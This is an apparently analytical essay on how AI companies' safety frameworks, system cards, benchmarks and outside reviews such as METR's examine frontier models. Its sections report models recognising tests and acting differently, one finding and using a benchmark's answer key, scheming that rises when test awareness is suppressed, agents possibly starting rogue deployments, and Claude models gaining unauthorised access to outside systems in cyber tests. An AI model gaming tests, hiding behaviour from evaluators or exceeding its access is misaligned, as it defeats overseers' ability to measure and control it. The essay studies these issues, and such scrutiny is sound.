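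Re-checking is harder to copy in AI evaluations. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology, so a large gap between the readings usually meant that the auditor's was wrong. Two teams testing an AI model can agree and both be wrong if neither draws out everything the model can do. A second test is most informative when it finds an ability that the first one missed.

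A second test adds more when the two teams make different mistakes. Suppose each team misses 40 per cent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same methods and miss the same models, the second test catches nothing new. Repeating a test with the same methods would still expose a tester who had been careless or had made up the result, which was the main problem in Gujarat. But the second team has to use different methods to find dangers that honest testers miss.

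The bonus for accuracy has the same limitation, since nobody can pay for accuracy without measuring it. Paying evaluators for each danger they find would be simpler but would encourage them to exaggerate, whereas the Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for accurate reports whether the factory was clean or dirty.

Surprise checks are also much harder to carry out on a model that can recognise a test from the questions than on a factory. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls on the day and turn them off afterwards. Unannounced repeat visits made this riskier.

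Sanctions seem more likely to carry over to AI, because they require less exact measurement. A regulator can punish a company for skipping a test or hiding a result without knowing how dangerous the model is. Factories in Gujarat presumably cut their pollution because accurate reports now reached an authority that could close them. If no authority can act on a report about a frontier model, better incentives for evaluators might make reports more honest but change little else.

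Authority inside the company probably matters too, but the evidence comes from workplace surveys and interviews, and no experiment has tested it at a frontier developer. Such authority would also be hard to observe, because an AI company makes only a few major releases a year, whereas Kalev and colleagues could count managers every year for three decades. A head of safety may have the formal power to stop a release for years before anyone learns whether the company will let them use it.

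## What company documents and studies of the tests show

Frontier AI companies publish many documents about their safety work that outsiders can study without asking for access. These mainly help in assessing policy-practice decoupling, because they record what companies have promised. Studies of the tests are more useful for assessing means-ends decoupling, where a company keeps its promise but doing so does little for safety.

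### What the safety frameworks promise

The most detailed scoring of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it left out and up to 100 per cent for a full, detailed commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

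Every company did badly by this standard, and the median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI got 33, and Cohere came last with 8. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score only 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
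| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call analysis and evaluation the weakest area, although the median for identifying risks is a point lower. Analysis includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, and no company stated a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

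Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for risks outside the categories they already knew about, and the other three scored at most 10 per cent. This is a serious gap, because a reassuring test result depends on testers having thought of every relevant threat.

The low scores for analysis could be because the science is young and nobody yet knows how to put a probability on an AI catastrophe. That explains the low governance scores much less well. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet eight of the AI companies scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven for internal audit. These scores are also hard to reconcile with Meyer and Rowan's theory, which would predict that companies adopt visible structures such as a risk officer for the sake of appearances. Perhaps investors and governments do not yet expect AI companies to have one, or the companies have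 such people and left them out of the framework.

SaferAI set a deliberately demanding standard, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company manages only 18 per cent of its risk. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

Their comparison of successive versions is more informative than the totals. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released its model Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI gave no clear justification. It may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, but the timing is what one would expect if it were fitting its standard to its product. xAI also showed policy-practice decoupling when it released Grok 4 without a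 model card, its name for a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

Google DeepMind also loosened the wording of its framework. An earlier version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, and the next version omitted that figure. The newer version also lets the company justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its standards in response to the others lowering theirs.

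### What companies did about their White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting on their capabilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looks for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

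Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, so a company could keep most of its promises in private and still score badly. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three criteria for protecting model weights, which suggests that the other companies could have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

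High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But half of the companies had no models that produce either, and most of these companies passed because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 per cent.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. A critic would expect companies to keep promises that help sales, such as reporting capabilities, and neglect those that give somebody the power to interfere. However, empowering a team is much harder to document than a capability, and the commitments never defined "empowering". The two researchers who scored the answers initially agreed on only 76 per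 cent of them, partly because the wording was so vague.

The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed company behaviour. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, scored 74 per cent on average, while the other companies scored 41 per cent. The members may have taken their promises more seriously, or they may have promised what they were already doing. The White House did not set up a system to monitor the commitments, so it relied on the good faith that Meyer and Rowan described.

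### Why scores cannot settle what companies do

Researchers have to see both a company's policy and its practice to observe policy-practice decoupling, and scoring a framework covers only the policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful habits and a brief framework could score lower than a company that ignores its impressive framework. They also award points for having a threshold without judging whether it is low enough to catch a dangerous model. Outsiders can see when a system card is missing, but they usually can't tell whether a company ran a test carelessly.

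Scores also depend on what a study measures. SaferAI gave xAI 16 per cent, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which used language models to judge how completely 50 AI models were documented, gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80 per cent. The two studies examined different documents for different things, so both scores may be fair, but a company can truthfully advertise the higher one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover companies' conduct as well as their promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic received a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used more varied outside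 testers. The experts chose their own weights, and one of the 37 indicators, whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, measures the company's opinions more than its safety.

According to the index, five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

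These companies changed their policies, which brought the policies closer to their practice without making the practice safer. Decoupling theory does not describe this very well, because in the classic case an organisation keeps its policy on paper and ignores it. An auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its current framework might find less decoupling after the change. Researchers therefore need to compare each framework with its earlier versions as well as with the company's conduct.

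### Test reports that leave out the argument

System cards are closer to practice because they report tests a company has run. In the spring of 2025, they often gave results without explaining why those results meant that a model was safe. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have put them at its High level. Its model o3 had matched or beaten human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the High threshold, or what result would have put it above. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, unlike the stronger Claude Opus 4, was below the threshold for biological weapons. Its report gave cut-off scores for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones Anthropic had based its judgment on.

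Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities. Its published evidence was six multiple-choice tests, on which it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human experts' scores, which showed that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and may have equalled them on the other three. Answering exam questions is much easier than making a weapon, so these results do not make the model dangerous. But Google DeepMind needed to make that argument, and without the expert scores, readers of its report could not tell that one was needed.

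Reed and colleagues were applying STREAM, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under this standard, a good report explains which threat a test is about, gives a sample question, describes how the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, compares the results with human performance, and states in advance what results would prove its conclusion wrong. If a detail would help an attacker, the company can leave it out and have an independent body confirm that the omitted detail is satisfactory.

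Reed and colleagues examined three reports, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that were among the most detailed of their time. More than two-thirds of the criteria were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. But seven criteria went unmet in all three. No report gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, or stated what would count against its conclusions.

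The last omission matters most for the theories. Ethics-washing and the audit society both predict reports that reassure readers whatever the tests find. Committing in advance to what would count as a bad result makes such reports much harder to write, and it takes very little effort. Authors could also have left this step out because they were hurried or had never thought of it, so the omission was weaker evidence in 2025 than it would be now that a published checklist includes this step.

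McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a company could describe a useless test perfectly and still meet the standard. Power might see a checklist for reports as another step away from what is being evaluated, but a detailed report also lets outsiders examine the test. Reed and colleagues showed that one of OpenAI's tests had hidden an improvement in o3, which they could not have done if OpenAI had not stated which format it used.

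A checklist for published results helps less with results that a company never publishes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore asks developers whether they ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it, and how they deal with "file-drawer" risks, the chance that inconvenient results go unpublished.

### Safety scores that measure general ability

Even complete and honest reports are of little use if the tests measure the wrong thing. Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper *Safetywashing* examines whether popular safety benchmarks measure safety or just how capable a model is. If they measure capability, a company can train a larger model and announce the rise in its safety scores as progress on safety, even though the scores would have risen without any safety work.

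They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put each test on the same scale and then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. In symbols, the capability score of model i is

Cᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where B is the table of scaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the models.

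Next, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. If no models tie, the formula for this measure, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and exactly opposite rankings give −100 per cent. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher one always meant a safer model.

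| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages. Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI that is more capable than they are. | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations. | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions. | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers of the kind people prefer. | 78.7% |
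| Discrim-Eval | The model treats different groups alike in decisions. | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists attempts to trick it into harmful answers. | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion. | −66.8% |
| WMDP | The model lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks. | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA barely differ from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability.

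The choice of formula can create the same problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. One popular measure, the Brier score, combines errors of calibration with a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. In a simplified form, the score is

Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

where c is the model's stated confidence and a is how often it is right at that confidence. A lower score is better. Take a model that is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. The score has improved greatly, although calibration was perfect in both cases. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with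 accuracy in language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had one of 20.1 per cent.

None of this requires companies to act in bad faith. Google DeepMind presented results from one part of a bias benchmark as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included that part only to check that models could answer the questions. A property that correlates highly with general capability can still be valuable, and a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is an improvement. But the company would probably have got that improvement by making a more capable model, so the score is poor evidence of any special effort on safety.

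### Why dangerous-capability scores should rise

This finding does not count against dangerous-capability tests, even though their scores also follow general capability very closely. WMDP, in the last row of the table, is an example. It consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A model that answers more of them correctly is more dangerous, so Ren and colleagues reversed the score. Without the reversal, the correlations would be positive, between 81 and 88 per cent.

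Such a test should behave this way, because a model that is better at biology in general will usually be better at the biology that could help an attacker. If models became much better at science and programming while their scores for hazardous knowledge stayed flat, testers should suspect that the test was broken or that the models were withholding correct answers. A company also cannot make its model look safer on this benchmark by making it more capable, because the reported danger goes up. Ren and colleagues concluded that such benchmarks were generally not prone to safetywashing.

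Their method still cannot show that a dangerous-capability test works. Scores on a vocabulary quiz might rise just as steeply with general ability, but nobody would use them to decide whether to release a model. A better check would compare several models of similar general ability to see whether those with higher scores on the hazardous questions give people more help with a harmful task. If they do not, a company learns little from the score that it could not have learned from an ordinary science test.

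The 2024 sample may also overstate how strong the agreement is at the frontier. It ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any demanding test will separate models that far apart. Companies now have to make decisions about models much closer in ability, where general ability may be a poorer guide to a particular danger.

### What a failed attempt can prove

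Dangerous-capability tests can err in the opposite direction, making a model look weaker than it is. *Safety Washing* broadens the term in its title to cover any case in which current tests systematically overestimate a language model's safety, including this sort of problem.

The format of a test question can hide an ability. On a test about solving problems in virus laboratories, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 per cent on this version and o1 scored 35 per cent. The easier format had apparently reached its ceiling and concealed the difference. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio recommended the harder version, so it did not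 ignore the designers' advice.

The number of attempts matters as well. Google DeepMind first gave a model one try at its test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several tries, and the figure rose to about 0.72. A real user can often try repeatedly and keep the best answer. If a model had a 15 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten would be

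1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80

The single-attempt score would be correct for one attempt but badly misleading about what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly.

A model can fail at a dangerous task many times in testing and still be capable of it. If a model succeeds once in every 100 attempts on average, testers who try 100 times have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An attacker who tries 500 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can reduce this problem by running more attempts, although the cost soon adds up.

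If a model fails a test because it lacks a tool, gives up too early or puts its answer in the wrong format, repeating the test will only reproduce the failure. Testers cannot try every prompt, tool and kind of extra training in advance, so someone outside the company may find a better method after release and show that the model can do what testers thought it could not. Testers can honestly report only that a model failed under stated conditions after a stated amount of effort, which is why STREAM asks for those details.

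This limit applies to conscientious and cynical testers alike, so a dangerous model passing a test is not by itself evidence of ethics-washing. The theories are more useful when a company knows about the limit but still writes as if the test result had settled whether the model is dangerous.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering difficult research questions, guessed that they came from a particular benchmark, found the answer key and used it. In another, Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with below 1 per cent of real conversations. Such signs also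 appear more often in models' internal activity than in what they write, so testers cannot rely on a model's written output to detect recognition.

Power's account has no close match for this problem. His auditors dealt with people who tidied their records before a visit, but the stock they counted in a warehouse was the same whether or not they were looking. The nearest parallel in industry is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning about misleading safety evidence. The cars contained software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. Engineers had to write that software on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn during training to treat tests differently without anyone at the company intending it. Honest testers at an honest company may then publish false reassurance.

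Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evaluators should restrict their safety claims accordingly. They start by measuring the gap between how often a model does something in test-like conditions (P_T) and how often it does the same thing in conditions like ordinary use (P_D):

ED = P_T − P_D

They call this gap the evaluation differential (ED). In their example, a model deceives people in 5 per cent of test cases, and its developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is no more than 10 per cent. Suppose other evidence indicates that being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, so that ED is −0.20. The rate in ordinary use is then 5 + 20 = 25 per cent, which is above the developer's limit even though the test result was below it.

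An average that combines tests and ordinary conversations cannot reveal a gap in a model's behaviour between the two. A model that behaved well in every test and badly in every conversation would score 50 per cent over equal numbers of each, as would a model that behaved well half the time in both. Averaging over more tests and conversations would not distinguish them. Detecting the gap requires measuring behaviour in each condition separately.

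How much of a claim survives depends on what kind of claim it is.

| Claim | What remains if the model behaves differently in tests |
|---|---|
| The model can do something. | The claim stands for the conditions of the test, since the testers saw it happen. |
| The model does something at a certain rate. | The test gives only a rough guide to the rate in ordinary use, or an upper or lower limit if the direction of the gap is known. |
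| The model stays within a safety limit. | The developer must withdraw the claim for ordinary use if the gap is large enough to break the limit. |
| Any claim for which nobody can measure the gap. | Readers should treat it as weakened until somebody can. |

To apply this, an auditor would first write down the exact claim and what result would disprove it. The auditor would then repeat the test in a setting that resembles ordinary use, removing possible clues one at a time to see which changed the model's behaviour. The report would print the developer's original claim beside the narrower claim the evidence supports.

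Vishwarupe and colleagues applied the method to three published cases and ran no new experiments. The most instructive case was OpenAI and Apollo Research's attempt to train models not to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims by deceiving people. Covert behaviour fell after the training, but the models also became more aware that they were being tested. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, covert behaviour rose again. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore let the developers claim that training reduced scheming in the tests, but not that it reduced scheming by the same amount in ordinary use.

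A capable model may also recognise an imitation of ordinary use as a test. Developers could also train a model until it stopped reacting to the clues auditors had published but still reacted to others. For some dangers, no realistic imitation exists. Almost nobody asks a model for help with a biological weapon in ordinary use, so an auditor would have little to compare the test with, and the claim that a model cannot give such help would usually belong in the last row of the table.

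Restricting claims in this way would narrow what Power called the expectations gap, because readers would see how little some reassuring results establish. He argued that auditors and regulators benefit from leaving that gap open, and AI companies have a similar interest. A company that adopted the method alone would have to publish weaker claims than its rivals, even if its models were safer.

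## What outside reviewers with inside access found

Published documents rarely show what evidence a company left out, so an outside reviewer needs inside access to identify it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published a series of reviews based on such access since October 2025, most of them about Anthropic. METR usually states what it saw and what the company could remove from the review, so its reviews are a fair test of Power's predictions about auditors.

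### The pilot of October 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage, by which it meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible, and gave METR the draft to check. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also received a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, samples from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds.

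METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep those intentions but stop writing them down. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question was useful without exposing a lie, because it led Anthropic to discover that its first answer was probably wrong.

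Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer models.

METR agreed that the risk was low. The final version of its review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. METR still thought Anthropic was overconfident on some points. In particular, it thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its reasoning.

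Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, and METR reports that the company changed nothing. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts in Anthropic's own report. METR found them small and reasonable, since the missing details could have helped competitors. Unlike the financial auditors Power complained about, METR published its criticisms, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers to the list of assumptions.

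### The spring reviews of 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR published one version of its review for the report Anthropic released on 11 February and another for a revision METR received on 3 March. It included an appendix on the differences, so readers could see which changes followed the first review. Anthropic also showed METR five passages that it left out of the public report.

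METR's May review was much harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of people using the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as "no". More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. METR's reviewers also drew on non-public material from the March review, including answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

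METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because, since the release of Opus 4.6, METR had run its own tests on the model and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research. This is a sensible way to form a belief about the risk, but a strange way for a company to pass a review, because the evidence that persuaded METR arrived too late to influence whether Anthropic released the model.

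### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI.

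METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to get substantially worse within months. A company that wanted only reassurance would not have commissioned a review to reach this conclusion.

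The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still redact confidential information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could also leave the project without anybody announcing that it had taken part.

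A company's undisclosed exit can distort a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join and METR privately reaches an alarming conclusion about four of them. If two of those four leave, the public report covers eight companies and includes alarming conclusions about 25% of them, rather than 40%. In the actual report, the four companies METR named stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left.

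METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR listed these omissions among the effects of needing the companies' goodwill, though an editor might also cut such claims for ordinary reasons.

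### The incidents of 2026 and the move inside

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests from a single evaluation partner. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, which staff found in August in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

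These incidents, together with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, led to a good deal more checking. Amodei pledged "employee-like access" in September, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive it. The team had six members, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

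This response to failure fits Power's theory well, since the failures happened during tests and the remedy was more testers. But the fourth incident is evidence against calling the extra checks a ritual. Anthropic found it because it had to prepare material for METR, and found it before METR had read any of that material.

Anthropic also said it wanted evaluators inside because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would examine it and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. This is an old and reasonable argument for auditing, but it holds only to the extent that evaluators can share the evidence, which the next two reviews tested.

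### The reviews of 20 October and 5 November

The first of these reviews still followed the old terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's August report to work from, and they called their review relatively lightweight. The section covers misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers changed some wording and improved a method in response to Anthropic's comments, but kept their conclusions.

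The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with any confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also believed, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

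On 5 November METR published two further documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought that by then those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for AI helping to double the pace of Anthropic's progress.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but that it could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested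 that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and a gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement. But the threshold was two, so anyone reading the public version would have thought the company was further from it than its own staff did. Nobody outside could have noticed this without seeing the private version, which is probably the best argument for inside access in these reviews.

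The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed-up directly. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

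The main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. The published numbers alone were consistent with the pace having doubled or having barely changed.

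METR had better evidence, but Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged, in words Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive.

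Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra relies on METR's judgement that AI is now the main cause of the speed-up, and points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that judgement.

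### Critical reviewers, reassuring conclusions

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low in October 2025, in May 2026 and twice that autumn. This repeated agreement is little evidence of whether METR was lenient, because a strict reviewer would also have agreed if the risk really was low. METR's reasons changed, however. In 2025 it found Anthropic's evidence rigorous enough to support the claim. In May 2026 it called the evidence inadequate, and by October its agreement rested mainly on the limits of the models, a reason that weakens as the models improve.

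Power thought an institution that exists to provide comfort would depend on auditors not finding too much. METR found a lot, including an error in a survey count, a doubtful answer about training and a public statement that was rosier than the private one. METR resembles the public auditors whom Power treated as an exception, but no official has to respond to its reviews. Legislators do occasionally listen to METR, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about the break-in at Hugging Face.

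The evidence on opacity is closer to what Power predicted. Anthropic's formal control over METR's text shrank between 2025 and November 2026, but the share of important evidence that readers could not see grew. The two changes are connected, because a reviewer who spends eleven weeks with the company's internal data has more confidential information to withhold than one who works from a draft report. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that fewer people can check.

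Redactions can also change how an argument looks to the public. METR could publish a benchmark index with a confidence interval but not the evidence it trusted more, so an argument that rested on several sources inside the company appears to rest mainly on one score. Power described organisations that turn their work into figures so that auditors can check it. Here the auditor saw richer evidence, but the company's redactions left the public mostly with the figure.

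Like METR, Anthropic's model Claude objected to what the company withheld. Anthropic had Claude review part of the August risk report and published the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Claude's complaint that the company had removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published a more abstract account. Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic makes it, but the criticism is specific, and Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

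Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the November investigation and would accept the cuts if it could not have happened without them, but thought Congress should demand the full text. Legislators could read the evidence in private, which would avoid the choice between publishing trade secrets and trusting a single evaluator. They also have powers that METR lacks.

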